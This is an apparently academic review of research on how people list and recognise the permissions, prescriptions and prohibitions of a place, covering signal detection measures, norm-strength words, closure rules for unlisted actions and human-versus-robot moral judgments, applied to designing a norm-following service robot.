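A high rate of yes answers can come from people who know a place's norms or from people who say yes to nearly everything. Signal detection theory offers a way to tell these apart. Psychologists developed it for tasks such as hearing a faint tone in noise, but it applies wherever people have to discriminate between two types of stimuli, as *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) points out. The National Academies explain that the method requires measuring both the hit rate, or how often people say yes when the signal is there, and the false-alarm rate, or how often they say yes when it isn't.

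In the recognition task, a yes to a local action counts as a hit and a yes to a nonlocal action counts as a false alarm. The index d′ (pronounced "d prime") is the difference between the two rates after a conversion, as set out in teaching material from the University of Birmingham:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations from the mean of a normal curve. A rate of 50 percent becomes 0, and 84 percent becomes about 1. For the permissions, z(0.972) is about 1.91 and z(0.661) is about 0.42, so d′ is about 1.49, the value that Sarathy and colleagues report.

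A d′ of 0 would mean that people accepted local and nonlocal actions equally often. The measure is based on a model in which each action gives people a stronger or weaker impression of being allowed in the scene, and they say yes whenever the impression is strong enough. In this model, a d′ of 1.49 means that the average local action makes an impression about one and a half standard deviations stronger than the average nonlocal one. People who say yes more readily will accept more actions of both kinds, but this should leave d′ roughly the same.

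Simple accuracy also depends on how much people lean toward yes. If yes to a local action and no to a nonlocal one count as correct, the permission group was right about 66 percent of the time. Under the usual assumptions of the theory, people who could tell the actions apart equally well but did not lean toward yes would have scored about 77 percent.

The rates for single scenes show how much the nonlocal actions affect d′. People accepted 99 percent of the local actions in both the library and the jogging path, but d′ is about 2.5 for the library and only 1.7 for the jogging path. (These values are rough, because d′ is very sensitive to rounding when a rate is close to 100 percent.) The jogging path probably has a lower d′ because more things are allowed there, and the difference is not evidence that people know its norms less well. In a hearing test, the experimenter knows whether there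 was a tone, but the recognition task has no such answer key. Running and walking both count as nonlocal in the library because few people listed them there, although running is usually forbidden and walking is fine. d′ measures how well people can distinguish one scene's list from the others, which is useful for checking the lists but is not the same as how accurately they know the rules.

### Measuring how strongly people insist

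Neither agreement nor the rate of yes answers measures norm strength. Nearly everyone accepts that you may sit in a library, but nobody insists that you do. People may also firmly enforce a rule that few of them think to mention.

Researchers often measure norms with numerical ratings. In the 2026 study of cultural variation, four language models estimated how people in a given society would rate behaviors such as arguing at a party, on a scale from −2.5 ("extremely inappropriate") to +2.5. Such ratings are easy to average, but they measure appropriateness, and an appropriate action isn't necessarily required. In his four studies from 2020, Malle instead looked for words that ordinary speakers already use to express how strong a norm is.

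For the first study, Malle searched dictionaries and thesauruses and assembled 23 terms for prescriptions and 23 for prohibitions, including a few for permissions to mark the weak end of each scale. People then dragged the terms of one kind into order, from very strongly prescribed or prohibited at the top to not prescribed or prohibited at the bottom. Different people arrived at similar orders, which suggests that the words aren't just synonyms. The average correlation between one person's ranking and the group's was 0.60 for prescriptions and 0.76 for prohibitions. Nine of the 94 people had rankings that ran against the group's, and without them the correlations rose to 0.69 and 0.88. For comparison, he calculated the same statistic for judgments of how good or bad various acts are, and found 0.68 for good acts and 0.72 for bad ones, so people seem to agree about the strength of these words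 roughly as well as they agree about the acts.

The second study replaced ranking with ratings from 1 to 10, since ranking forces people to put words in order even if they see no difference. It analyzed ratings from 393 people, who each rated one of two shorter lists. Some words appeared in both lists, to test whether a word seems stronger or weaker depending on the words around it. The surrounding words made almost no difference, with average ratings differing by only 0.09 points. For terms that appeared in both studies, the average ratings correlated with the earlier rankings at 0.98.

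In the third study, 202 people imagined joining a new community and learning its norms. They judged how strongly the community wanted its members to do or avoid an action described with words such as "required" or "forbidden". They also rated permission words on a scale from −1 (slightly discouraged) to +1 (slightly encouraged). "Discretionary" was almost exactly neutral (−0.05), but "permitted" leaned toward encouragement (0.41) and "tolerated" toward discouragement (−0.25). Designers may therefore get a different list if they ask what people tolerate rather than what they permit.

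The fourth study combined the two methods. Malle analyzed 190 people, who ranked eight terms and then rated them from 1 to 11. He kept only those whose 95 percent intervals did not overlap with their neighbors' in either task, which left five levels on each side:

| Level | Prescription | Average rating | Prohibition | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (strongest) | required | 10.30 | forbidden | 10.58 |
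| 4 | expected | 8.87 | barred | 9.47 |
| 3 | called for | 7.31 | unacceptable | 7.31 |
| 2 | encouraged | 6.31 | objectionable | 5.89 |
| 1 (weakest) | suggested | 5.36 | frowned upon | 4.25 |

The order of the words is well supported, since most of them had already received distinct ratings in the earlier studies. The exact numbers are less certain. The intervals are for average ratings, and individual ratings vary much more. Judging from the width of the intervals, ratings of "suggested" had a standard deviation of about two points, while their average is only one point below that of "encouraged". If one nurse tells a robot that an action is encouraged and another calls it suggested, the robot can't safely conclude that the first nurse means something stronger.

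Malle also leaves open whether the steps on the scale are equal, and whether the words keep their strength when people apply them to different actions. An unacceptable way to treat a patient may be much worse than an unacceptable way to load a cart. These questions matter if a designer wants to convert the words into numbers on the scale from −1 to +1. Stretching the ratings evenly over that range would give "called for" a strength of 0.63 and "unacceptable" −0.63, which implies that a robot should be indifferent between failing to do something called for and doing something unacceptable. But different people rated the two words, in answer to different questions, so the matching averages don't show that the norms are equally strong.

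The words can be used in either task. In the listing task, some people would type what is required in a patient's room and others what is suggested there. But using all ten words for eight scenes would take 400 people, with 20 people per list and four scenes per person. The lists would probably overlap too, since a person asked what is frowned upon may well include things that are forbidden.

Words that grade how strongly an action is forbidden or required seem better suited to the recognition task. The researcher could show respondents an action that somebody has already listed, such as entering a patient's room unannounced, and ask them to choose the word that fits it best, from "forbidden" through "discretionary" to "required". Each person can then grade dozens of actions. Because the question isn't yes-or-no, people who tend to say yes can't inflate the result.

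## How prohibitions differ from permissions and prescriptions

People find it harder to list what is forbidden in a place than what is required or allowed there. In their 2021 study, Malle and colleagues found this difference in all three listing measures, and a related one in the recognition task, where people only had to answer yes or no. The listing figures below come from 119 people, about 40 for each type of norm, and the recognition figures come from the 322 who remained after exclusions.

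| Measure | Prescriptions | Permissions | Prohibitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norms listed per scene | 6.37 | 7.03 | 4.95 |
| Average agreement, top ten | 37% | 38% | 27% |
| Top-ten norms found in one scene only | 87.5% | 82.5% | 48.8% |
| Local actions accepted | 95% | 98% | 83% |
| Nonlocal actions accepted | 51% | 65% | 68% |
| Time to accept a local action | 1,087 ms | 1,095 ms | 1,522 ms |
| Time to accept a nonlocal action | 1,330 ms | 1,318 ms | 1,374 ms |

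To "accept" a prohibition means to say yes, this is forbidden here.

The numbers of prescriptions and prohibitions people gave differed by about two thirds of a standard deviation, which is a fairly large gap. Typing speed doesn't explain it, since prohibitions were no longer than other answers and the gap remained when Malle and colleagues adjusted for length.

The lower agreement on prohibitions is mostly the same result in another form. If we add up the agreement scores of every norm listed for a scene, we get the number of norms that the average person listed:

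sum of agreement over all norms = average number of norms per person

The top ten prohibitions average 27 percent agreement each, so together they account for about 2.7 of a typical person's 4.95 answers, or 55 percent. The share is 58 percent for prescriptions and 54 percent for permissions. These shares are approximate because one person may type the same norm in two wordings. People's answers cluster on the common norms about equally in all three cases, and agreement on prohibitions is lower mainly because people list fewer of them. The 27 percent figure is therefore not a sign that people dispute what is forbidden.

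Prohibitions were also less specific to context than prescriptions. Of the 80 top-ten prohibitions, 39 belonged to a single scene, compared with 70 of the 80 prescriptions. According to the 2020 paper by Malle and colleagues, the average prohibition also appeared in the top tens of 1.05 other scenes, while the average prescription appeared in 0.125. One prohibition was in the top ten for five of the eight scenes.

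### How well people recognize prohibitions

In the recognition task, people accepted local prescriptions 44 percentage points more often than nonlocal ones, but local prohibitions only 15 points more often. The d′ values were 1.44 for prescriptions and 0.50 for prohibitions. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, someone shown one local and one nonlocal action and asked which belonged to the scene would answer correctly about 85 percent of the time for prescriptions and 64 percent for prohibitions.

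Malle and colleagues conclude that people have trouble telling local prohibitions from nonlocal ones. They rejected the simpler explanation that people accept nonlocal prohibitions because many prohibitions hold in several places. Their reasons were that d′ was low and that people in the prohibition group leaned less toward yes. They measured this lean with β, for which 1 means no lean and smaller values mean a stronger lean toward yes. β was 0.71 for prohibitions and 0.37 for prescriptions.

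Neither figure rules out the simpler reading. As with permissions, a correct yes to a nonlocal action still counts as a false alarm and lowers d′. The difference in β is also less informative than it looks, because β depends on d′:

ln β = c × d′

The criterion, c, also measures how much people lean toward yes, with 0 meaning no lean. When d′ is small, β must be close to 1 unless the lean is extreme. The acceptance rates in the table give a c of about −0.84 for prescriptions and −0.71 for prohibitions, so the two groups leaned toward yes to a similar degree.

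People accepted local prohibitions, those from the scene's own list, 83 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for local prescriptions. There seems to be some real disagreement about prohibitions, though much less than the listing figures suggest.

### Activation and retrieval

Malle and colleagues explain the pattern by what each type of norm is for. Someone who walks into a library needs to know what to do there, so it helps if seeing the bookshelves immediately brings the prescriptions to mind. Prohibitions only rule actions out, and there are so many in a library that thinking of them all on arrival would waste effort. On this account, people retrieve a prohibition only when they consider the action it forbids. In the paper's example, a beach that doesn't permit nudity needs an explicit rule because some beaches do permit it, but no beach needs a rule against murder.

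The account predicts that if a picture has already activated a prescription, people should recognize that prescription quickly when it appears on the screen and take longer over an action from another scene. If people look up prohibitions one at a time, local prohibitions should have no such advantage. The results largely fit these predictions. People accepted local prescriptions 243 milliseconds faster than nonlocal ones, and local permissions 223 milliseconds faster. They accepted both local and nonlocal prohibitions slowly.

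People were 148 milliseconds slower to accept local prohibitions than nonlocal ones, although the account predicts no difference. The reversal appeared in both sets of scenes, and Malle and colleagues say they have no ready explanation. They suspect a slight aberration, because a replication with entirely new scenes, still under way when they wrote, showed equal times.

The choice of actions could explain this. The statistical model accounted for differences between people and between scenes but not between individual actions, so a few phrases that take long to read could have shifted the average. Another possibility is that local prohibitions are often borderline cases. People may list nudity as forbidden on a beach because someone might do it there, and such cases may need more thought than an action that is plainly out of place.

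Other researchers have found independent evidence that forbidden actions seldom come to mind. *Social norms govern what behaviors come to mind* (2023) reports five main studies and several supplementary ones, with 5,488 people in total. Participants said they were far less likely to think of behaviors that broke a situation's norms, even when those behaviors would have satisfied a drive. When tested on noticing changes in a scene, they were also worse at tracking objects relevant to their goal if using those objects would have broken a norm.

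Similarly, Phillips and Cushman (2017), in *Morality constrains the default representation of what is possible*, found that people who have to answer fast are more inclined to call immoral actions impossible, although they know better on reflection. Watkins and Brandt (2019) replicated this effect in *The moral landscape of war*. In their review *How we know what not to think*, Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019) conclude that people by default consider actions that are both likely and generally valuable. This shortcut is usually efficient because immoral actions rarely solve the problem at hand, according to TheScienceBreaker's *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible*. But it works against a respondent who has 60 seconds to list forbidden actions, because people don't normally consider such actions.

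These studies support the claim that prohibitions are hard to list, but suggest a somewhat different mechanism. In Malle and colleagues' account, the action comes to mind first and the prohibition follows. *Social norms govern what behaviors come to mind* argues that norms keep the action from coming to mind. In its field study, a rule against using laptops in class reduced both students' temptation to multitask and their actual multitasking over the term, while encouraging self-control did not. A prohibition that reduces temptation seems to act before anyone deliberates about the action. The recognition task can't distinguish between the two accounts, because it presents the action to people and so can't show whether it would have come to mind unprompted.

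### Negation, negativity and safe scenes

The prohibition question may have been harder to understand. "What are you not allowed to do here?" contains a negation, and in the recognition task "Are you not allowed to do this here?" is also ambiguous, because "no" can mean "no, you aren't". Excluding people who said yes to very few local actions would have removed anyone who consistently read the question that way, but not people who did so occasionally.

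The word "not" can explain only a small part of the difference. When the follow-up study asked what is "forbidden" instead of "not allowed", people still named fewer prohibitions, agreed on them less, and gave ones that were less specific to the context. In the recognition task, people took about 100 milliseconds longer with "not allowed" than with "forbidden", but 435 milliseconds longer with local prohibitions than with local prescriptions. In the 2020 paper's initial group of 100 people, acceptance rates for prohibitions were between 70 and 82 percent under both wordings.

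Malle and colleagues removed the negative word, but "forbidden" still has a negative meaning, since a forbidden action is one that people are required not to do. The times for "no" answers suggest that this matters. People took an average of 1,443 milliseconds to say no for prescriptions, 1,715 for permissions and 1,779 for prohibitions. Malle and colleagues think people are slow to deny a permission because this amounts to calling the action forbidden. Denying a prohibition amounts to calling the action allowed, which people do quickly when asked about permission, yet these denials were the slowest of all. Part of the delay therefore seems to come from having to think about what is forbidden, whatever the answer.

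Malle and colleagues found that prohibitions were less closely tied to their contexts and harder to think of than permissions and prescriptions. Psychologists have found in many areas that bad events affect people more than good ones, and Malle and colleagues had reasoned that if this held for norms, the result would be the opposite. The finding counts against a negativity effect in what a scene brings to mind, though not in how people judge violations.

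The choice of mostly calm scenes is a more serious concern, because dangerous scenes might bring more prohibitions to mind. An experiment in *Proscriptive versus Prescriptive Morality* (Janoff-Bulman, Sheikh and Hepp, 2009) gives some support for this. In it, 94 students solved a paper maze by leading a mouse to its home. One version showed the dark silhouette of an owl above the maze, another showed a piece of cheese beside the mouse's door, and a third showed neither. The students then completed up to ten sentences about what people should or should not do to be moral. "Should not" sentences made up 52 percent of the total after the owl version, 43 percent after the cheese version and 41 percent after the plain one.

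So even a slight hint of threat changed what people thought of. The owl changed the mix of answers but not the total number of sentences. Because the experiment concerned morality in general, it doesn't show how many prohibitions people would list for a building site or an operating room.

The second study in the same paper fits less well with the view that prohibitions are hard to think of. Janoff-Bulman and colleagues gave 89 students ten lines each to fill in, some with sentences beginning "I should" and the others with sentences beginning "I should not". The "should not" group listed 7.64 items on average and the "should" group 6.49, the opposite of what Malle and colleagues found. The most common "should nots" were lying, hurting others, cheating and stealing.

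These students saw no picture, which may explain the difference. If a scene mainly activates prescriptions, removing it should remove the advantage of prescriptions. Familiarity could also explain the difference. People hear general moral prohibitions from childhood, and Janoff-Bulman and colleagues note that eight of the Ten Commandments are prohibitions, but nobody teaches a comparable list for boardrooms. The two teams' studies also differed in respondents, instructions and subject matter, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the picture. The comparison does make it unlikely that prohibitions are hard to list under all conditions. The difficulty may be limited to prohibitions specific to a particular place, which are the ones a robot's designer needs to collect.

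The students also worded their "should nots" more concretely than their "shoulds". On a scale from 1 (concrete) to 4 (abstract), the "should nots" averaged 1.65 and the "shoulds" 2.56. For example, people wrote that they should not steal and that they should be kind. A designer can turn "don't steal" into a constraint on particular actions far more easily than "be kind", so the prohibitions that people do supply may be relatively easy to use.

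### Strictness and blame

People could still care a great deal about a type of norm that they rarely list. In another of their studies, Janoff-Bulman and colleagues gave 173 students 20 short scenarios about someone considering an action. Half of the actions were good, such as giving a homeless man two dollars for a night in a shelter, and half were bad, such as buying an expensive television while sinking further into debt. The students felt equally strongly that people should do the good things and should not do the bad ones, with average ratings of 6.83 and 6.94 out of 9. But they considered the good actions more a matter of personal preference (6.85) than the bad ones (6.17).

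Another 179 students read versions in which the person had done the wrong thing, and rated it from 1 (very strongly disapprove) to 9 (very strongly approve). They judged doing something bad (average 3.55) more harshly than failing to do something good (4.36). But in a study of 178 students, people who did something good seemed more moral (6.76) than people who refrained from something bad (5.36).

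The differences in preference and blame are less than one point on a nine-point scale, and all the respondents were students at one American university. They also judged people, and robots may not receive the same blame. Even so, designers have reason to worry about short lists of prohibitions. If blame follows the same pattern on a hospital ward, people will resent a robot more for reading a patient's chart aloud to a visitor, which is forbidden, than for leaving out a pleasant greeting. The listing task would then be weakest at collecting the norms whose violation people resent most.

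More recent work also finds differences between the two types of norm, though it does not repeat the listing task. In *Differentiating Social and Moral Norms in Perceived Internalization*, Deutchman and Yang (2026) asked 535 people to each rate four things one should do and four things one should avoid, all from a single domain such as harm or convention. They had planned to pool the two kinds of behavior, but analyzed them separately because the patterns differed so much. For things to avoid, people rated harmful behaviors about 11 points more important on a 100-point scale than breaches of convention. For things to do, the difference was about one point and not statistically significant. Both figures are adjusted for people's other ratings of the behaviors. The results suggest that prohibitions vary more in importance than a plain list shows, so a robot shouldn't treat everything that is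 "not allowed" as equally serious.

*Is Thou Shalt Not > Thou Shalt?*, a meta-analysis on the program of an August 2026 conference, starts from the premise that existing experiments have not settled whether people obey prohibitions more reliably than prescriptions. Only Malle's own team has so far replicated the finding that people list fewer prohibitions.

### Collecting more prohibitions

A design team that relies on listing alone will probably end up with too few prohibitions. Recruiting more respondents helps, though not with prohibitions that nobody thinks of. If one person in 20 would think of a particular prohibition, a group of 20 has a 36 percent chance of missing it, while a group of 60 has about a 5 percent chance. The team would also have to keep rare answers instead of only the ten most common, at least where a violation could do harm.

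For those, the team has to supply the action and ask whether it is forbidden. Candidates can come from several places:

- **The robot's own abilities.** Anything the robot can physically do in a patient's room is worth asking about, including actions that no nurse would consider, such as parking in front of the door to recharge.
- **Prohibitions from other scenes.** People accepted 68 percent of the nonlocal prohibitions in the recognition task, so a list from the hallway is a good source of questions about the break room.
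- **Prescriptions turned around.** "Be quiet" suggests asking about shouting or playing music. This won't work for every norm. Janoff-Bulman and colleagues point out that "do not lie" and "tell the truth" are nearly equivalent, but that "do not steal" has no obvious positive counterpart.

Large surveys already supply the behaviors instead of asking people to list them. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) covers 150 everyday norms with 25,422 people in 90 societies, and sorting that many free lists by hand would be very laborious. For a single hospital, Ziems and colleagues' format may be more helpful. They gave workers a setting and a behavior, such as asking for a toothbrush at the dentist's office, and asked them to describe the conditions that would make it expected or unexpected. They paid an 18-cent bonus for each additional condition.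 A nurse answering this way might say that entering a patient's room is normally fine but not during an examination, an exception that a yes-or-no question would miss.

A team that shows respondents only the hallway, the break room and a patient's tidy room repeats the limitation of the original eight scenes. It could add the medication store, an isolation room and the area around an MRI scanner, where a metal object can become a projectile. It could also show an ordinary room at a dangerous moment, such as when a patient is trying to get out of bed alone. Because threat shifts people's attention toward what they should not do, the team should collect prescriptions for these scenes separately. Otherwise, the robot may have rules about what to avoid in an emergency but none about how to help.

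Written sources, such as the textbooks and manuals that Malle and colleagues recommend, can supply prohibitions that respondents forget. Incident records would also help. A hospital's reports of falls, medication errors and privacy complaints can document violations that an observer on the ward would rarely see, and each report suggests an action to ask about. The team still has to ask, because staff may neither follow a manual's rule nor expect each other to follow it, and an accident may have happened without anyone breaking a rule.

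Malle and colleagues also propose letting members of the community correct a robot's plans before it enters the building, through a game in which a simulated robot suggests how it would carry out a task. They consider this safe setting especially important for prohibitions, because they expect human teachers to volunteer prescriptions more readily. If the robot suggests wheeling the medication cart into a room where a doctor is examining someone, the nurse can object without having to think of the prohibition unprompted.

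## What to assume about actions nobody listed

No set of lists will mention everything a robot could do, so the robot needs some assumption about the actions left out. It cannot safely assume that an action missing from the list of permissions is forbidden. In textbook logic everything required is also allowed, yet in the lists that Malle and colleagues collected, 30 of the 80 most common prescriptions (the 37.5 percent mentioned earlier) were missing from the top ten permissions for the same scenes. A robot that made this assumption would treat those 30 required actions as forbidden.

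### Why required actions go missing from the permission lists

The 60-second limit probably explains little, because most people stopped typing before it ran out. The number of allowed actions seems more important. A library requires a few things of its visitors and allows many, so people can think of reading, sitting and using the computers instead of a duty such as being quiet. The top-ten cutoff also matters, because a duty that only two or three people typed could easily miss it.

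The word "allowed" may also steer people away from duties, because in conversation it suggests "not required", which linguists call a scalar inference. Van Tiel, in *Approaches to scalar inferences*, illustrates the standard explanation with the weather. Someone who says rain is likely could have said it is certain, so if the speaker is cooperative and knows the forecast, the listener concludes that it isn't. By the same reasoning, "you're allowed to be quiet here" suggests that you don't have to be. A speaker can add "in fact, you have to be" without contradiction, so the suggestion is not part of the literal meaning.

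These hints are much stronger for some words than for others. In 2016 van Tiel and colleagues tested 43 pairs of weaker and stronger words, including "allowed" and "obligatory". According to Linglib's *Scalar Diversity*, an online record of the data, the share of people who took the weaker word to mean that the stronger one did not apply ranged from 4 to 100 percent across pairs. The average was about 62 percent when the stronger word marked an endpoint, as "obligatory" arguably does, and about 25 percent otherwise.

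An experiment by Wong, Yang and colleagues (*“Must” people reason logically with “permission” in daily situations?*, 2024) suggests that the hint of "not required" in "permitted" isn't strong enough to make people reject the word for things that everyone does. They showed 150 English speakers pictures of eight students, with anywhere from none to all of them wearing a red tie, and asked how well various sentences described the scene. As more students wore a tie, agreement with "it is optional for students to wear a red tie" rose and then fell, while agreement with "students are permitted to wear a red tie" kept rising. If people took "permitted" to mean "not required", agreement with the second sentence should also have fallen when all eight wore ties. However, the pictures showed only what the students did, and eight students might all wear ties by choice. The hint could also affect which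 actions people think of without making them reject a sentence.

Malle and colleagues also report that, of the five most common prescriptions in each scene, half were missing from the permissions. They don't say whether they searched the top five permissions or the top ten. If they searched the top ten, the most obvious duties were missing twice as often as the less obvious ones (20 of 40 against 10 of 40), which fits the conversational hint better than it fits competition for space. If they searched the top five, the shorter list could explain the whole increase.

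Researchers could settle this by asking new respondents whether each of the 30 missing actions is allowed. The recognition task did not test this, because its permission group judged only actions from the permission lists. Until then, a designer can fix the mismatch by adding every prescribed action to the list of allowed actions.

### Permitted, or merely not forbidden

Copying the prescriptions across still leaves many actions that are on no list. "Allowed" can mean two things. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright called an action weakly permitted if no norm forbids it, and strongly permitted if an authority has considered it and decided to permit it. The textbook definition of "permissible" as "not forbidden" captures only weak permission.

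A robot records a strong permission as an entry, whereas an action with no entry is weakly permitted. Suppose a library's rules permit water bottles and don't mention coffee. If the library then bans all drinks, the ban contradicts the entry for water, and somebody has to decide which rule holds. The weak permission for coffee simply disappears. Weak permissions are also less reliable the more prohibitions are missing from the list, and people list few prohibitions.

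A closure rule tells a learner how to treat the actions that no entry covers. The liberty rule allows whatever is not forbidden, and residual prohibition forbids whatever is not allowed. If A is the list of allowed actions and F the list of forbidden ones, then for any action x:

liberty: if x is not in F, x is allowed

residual prohibition: if x is not in A, x is forbidden

Under liberty, a robot needs only weak permission to act, meaning that the action isn't forbidden, but under residual prohibition it needs strong permission, meaning that the action is explicitly allowed. As long as the allowed list (A) and the forbidden list (F) don't overlap, the two rules disagree only about actions on neither list.

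Neither rule fits the answers in the recognition task well. People accepted about two thirds of the permissions borrowed from other scenes and a similar share of the borrowed prohibitions. Residual prohibition would have wrongly forbidden the actions people accepted as permitted, and liberty would have wrongly allowed the ones they accepted as forbidden. Some people's tendency to say yes may inflate both shares, and the borrowed actions are not a random sample of everything a robot might do.

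### Which closure rule people infer

People often have to fill such gaps themselves, since nobody teaches them a rule for every case. In *Unspoken Rules* (2018), the philosophers Shaun Nichols and Gerald Gaus proposed that learners choose a closure rule by asking why a teacher picked these particular examples. A helpful teacher would save time by naming what is forbidden if most things are allowed, and what is allowed if most things are forbidden.

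Such evidence could add up quickly. As an invented example, suppose a teacher in a mostly free system states a prohibition 80 percent of the time and a permission 20 percent of the time, and a teacher in a mostly restricted system does the reverse. A learner who starts out undecided should favor the free system by 16 to 1 (0.8² to 0.2²) after hearing two prohibitions, but should remain undecided after hearing one prohibition and one permission.

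Nichols and Gaus found the predicted pattern in several experiments. People who learned prohibitions inferred liberty, and people who learned permissions inferred residual prohibition. Gaus and Nichols report the same result in *Moral Learning in the Open Society*. But people who learned one rule of each kind still tended to infer liberty, which suggests that they favored it from the start. This tendency was weaker when the new action might be harmful.

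Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023), in *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, repeated the experiment with 80 adults and added a version about obligations with 40 more. Participants read about a farm with red, blue, yellow and green barns, where the mice have a rule book with only two rules. Depending on the group, mice were allowed to visit the red and yellow barns, must not visit them, or must visit them. Participants then rated the status of visiting the green barn from 1 to 6:

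| Rules about the red and yellow barns | Green barn permissible | Green barn forbidden | Green barn obligatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two permissions | 1.93 | 5.02 | 1.34 |
| Two prohibitions | 5.74 | 1.52 | 2.36 |
| Two obligations | 4.02 | 2.68 | 1.32 |

The difference between permissions and prohibitions is very large for a six-point scale. The effect of obligations was less clear. Stegall and colleagues conclude that adults infer liberty from obligations, but the average of 4.02 for "permissible" did not differ significantly from the midpoint of 3.5. The standard deviation was 2.27, close to the maximum possible for that average, so respondents probably split into those who were sure the green barn was fine and those who were sure it wasn't.

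They also tested 103 children aged four to six, using the words "okay", "not okay" and "have to". After two permissions, 23 of 34 children said the green barn was not okay, and after two prohibitions, 25 of 35 said it was okay. After two obligations, 23 of 33 said it was not okay, so the children were more restrictive than the adults. *Reasoning Beyond Explicit Rules* (2026), which probably includes many of the same children, brought the sample to 120 and found that children who learned prohibitions remained restrictive about new actions until age five.

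None of the three groups of adults thought that a mouse had to visit the green barn. This suggests treating unlisted actions as not required by default. But Stegall and colleagues cite evidence that young children think people are obliged to help even a stranger. Probably nobody shown a picture of a quiet library would list "help someone who has fallen off a ladder", so a robot that recognized only listed duties would not stop to help.

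There is a more basic problem with applying these experiments to a robot's lists. The mice's rule book was complete, and the inference depends on a teacher who chose what to mention. Respondents in a listing task mention permissions because a researcher asked for them. A robot that reasoned like the adults in the experiment would infer from a library's permission list that unlisted actions are forbidden, and from its prohibition list that they are allowed, although both lists describe the same library. When judging unlisted actions, the robot should therefore ignore whether the rules from a survey are permissions or prohibitions. That distinction is better evidence when a librarian, unprompted, tells the robot two things it must not do.

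### How widely a rule applies

Some gaps come from not knowing how far a listed rule extends. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, studied how people work out whom a rule covers. They point out that most rules don't apply to everyone, but people rarely state the limits. For example, only cashiers may take money from the register. In their study, 480 adults and 120 children aged five to eight saw members of one of two made-up groups violate an unfamiliar rule, then judged whether the rule also applied to the other group.

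If the groups are equally large and break a rule equally often, four violations in a row by members of one particular group would be a 1 in 16 coincidence if the rule bound everyone, but would be expected if it bound only that group. Adults and the seven- and eight-year-olds adjusted their judgments to the evidence, while younger children assumed that the rule applied to everyone. Overall, people inferred broad rules more often than an unbiased statistical model predicted.

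A library robot might see a librarian stop several visitors from going behind the desk. It won't return books there if it decides that the rule covers everyone. If it decides that the rule covers only visitors, it still needs a closure rule to determine what staff may do behind the desk.

Rules can also differ in whether they prohibit only causing an outcome or also letting it happen or continue. *Rational Rules* (Nichols, 2021) offers a statistical account of how people come to think that a rule prohibits only causing the outcome. "Don't leave books on the floor" clearly forbids the robot to put them there, but the list doesn't specify whether the robot must also pick up a book that a visitor dropped.

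### A library robot with two lists

Suppose a library robot has the seven permissions from Sarathy and colleagues' survey, such as reading and using computers. Its list of prohibitions, invented for this example, contains shouting, running, eating and damaging books. The robot finds a pile of open books on a table with nobody there, and neither list includes clearing them away.

If the robot assumes liberty, it reshelves the books, and a reader who had only gone to the restroom loses their place in every one. If it assumes residual prohibition, it leaves the books alone, and every table may be covered by evening. It could also ask a librarian, who knows whether the reader is coming back but would have to interrupt other work to answer.

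The choice depends on how likely the action is to be forbidden and how much each mistake costs. If p is the probability that the action is forbidden, the expected costs are:

acting = p × cost of doing something forbidden

refraining = (1 − p) × cost of not doing something allowed

asking = cost of the interruption

This assumes that the person answers correctly. The table uses invented penalties, with an interruption set at 1, and includes two other unlisted actions for comparison.

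| Action | p | Cost if forbidden and done | Cost if allowed and not done | Acting | Refraining | Asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving across the room | 0.05 | 2 | 10 | **0.1** | 9.5 | 1 |
| Clearing away unattended books | 0.5 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 2 | **1** |
| Recording what each visitor reads | 0.9 | 50 | 1 | 45 | **0.1** | 1 |

A single default for all unlisted actions would be a poor choice, because the best policy differs from action to action. Strict residual prohibition, which forbids anything not listed as allowed, would immobilize the robot, because nobody thought moving around was worth listing. Strict liberty, which allows anything not listed as forbidden, would let it record what every visitor reads. The finding that people are less inclined to assume potentially harmful actions are allowed supports the same conclusion as the table.

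The value of p also depends on the place. A rough starting value, at least for ordinary actions that are common elsewhere, is the share of borrowed permissions that people rejected in the recognition task. This was 0.57 for the library and 0.25 for the jogging path, so a robot could reasonably act on its own judgment more often on the jogging path.

The table understates the burden of asking because the robot in it asks only once. Asking about every available action in each new scene, as the robot Pepper did, would soon exhaust a librarian. A robot can ask less often if it saves each answer as a strong permission or an explicit prohibition, but then it has to know which situations the answer covers. "Yes, clear those" may apply only to that pile of books. A better question would be how long books should lie unattended before the robot clears them. Asking also fails when there is nobody to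 ask, or when the situation can't wait, as with the person who has fallen off the ladder.

The robot also has to recognize when the list doesn't settle whether an action is allowed. It might describe the same arm movement as "tidying a table", which sounds harmless, or as "taking a reader's things", which doesn't. Before applying any default, it should check whether a broader entry already covers the action. Whispering is not on the list of prohibitions, but a rule against talking might include it.

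Gaps in a list of prohibitions are especially risky with a robot because the people who wrote the list had human visitors in mind. They wouldn't think to forbid memorizing every face in the room, reading twenty screens at once or standing motionless behind a reader's chair all night, since visitors can't or wouldn't do these things. Under liberty, a robot would be allowed to do all of them. Residual prohibition is the safer default for abilities that people lack, until the library's staff and visitors have considered each one.

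## Whether rules given for people also hold for robots

Everyone who did the listing task answered as a person, in a role such as farm worker. A designer who puts the answers into a robot assumes that the same rules hold when a machine does the job. To test this, psychologists tell some people a story about a human and others the same story about a robot, then compare their judgments. The results suggest that people expect robots to follow mostly the same rules as humans. But they often blame a robot differently, and they sometimes react more strongly when it breaks a rule.

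It matters which judgment the researchers asked for. Before an agent acts, people can judge what it should or may do. Afterward, they can judge whether the act was wrong and how much blame the agent deserves. Only a judgment about what the agent should do translates directly into a rule. Blame also depends on intentions and reasons, as in the example of Sharon's T-shirt. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021) add in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* that it depends on whether the agent could have prevented the outcome. Suppose a nurse assistant and a robot both enter a patient's room unannounced. People may think both broke the same rule and both acts were wrong, yet blame the robot less because they hold its programmer responsible.

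### Sacrificing one person to save four

Malle, Scheutz and three colleagues published the first direct comparison in 2015, based on two online experiments with 316 people. They set the trolley dilemma, a standard test case in moral philosophy, in a coal mine. A repairman, or an "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot", sees a train with no brakes carrying four miners toward a wall. Switching the train to a side rail would save the four but kill a miner working there.

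One experiment asked whether it was permissible for the robot or the repairman to switch the train. Komatsu and colleagues reanalyzed 127 of the answers and found that 73.5 percent of people said yes for the robot and 65.4 percent for the repairman. With so few people, the margin of error on that difference is about 16 points either way, so the result is weak evidence that the norms differ.

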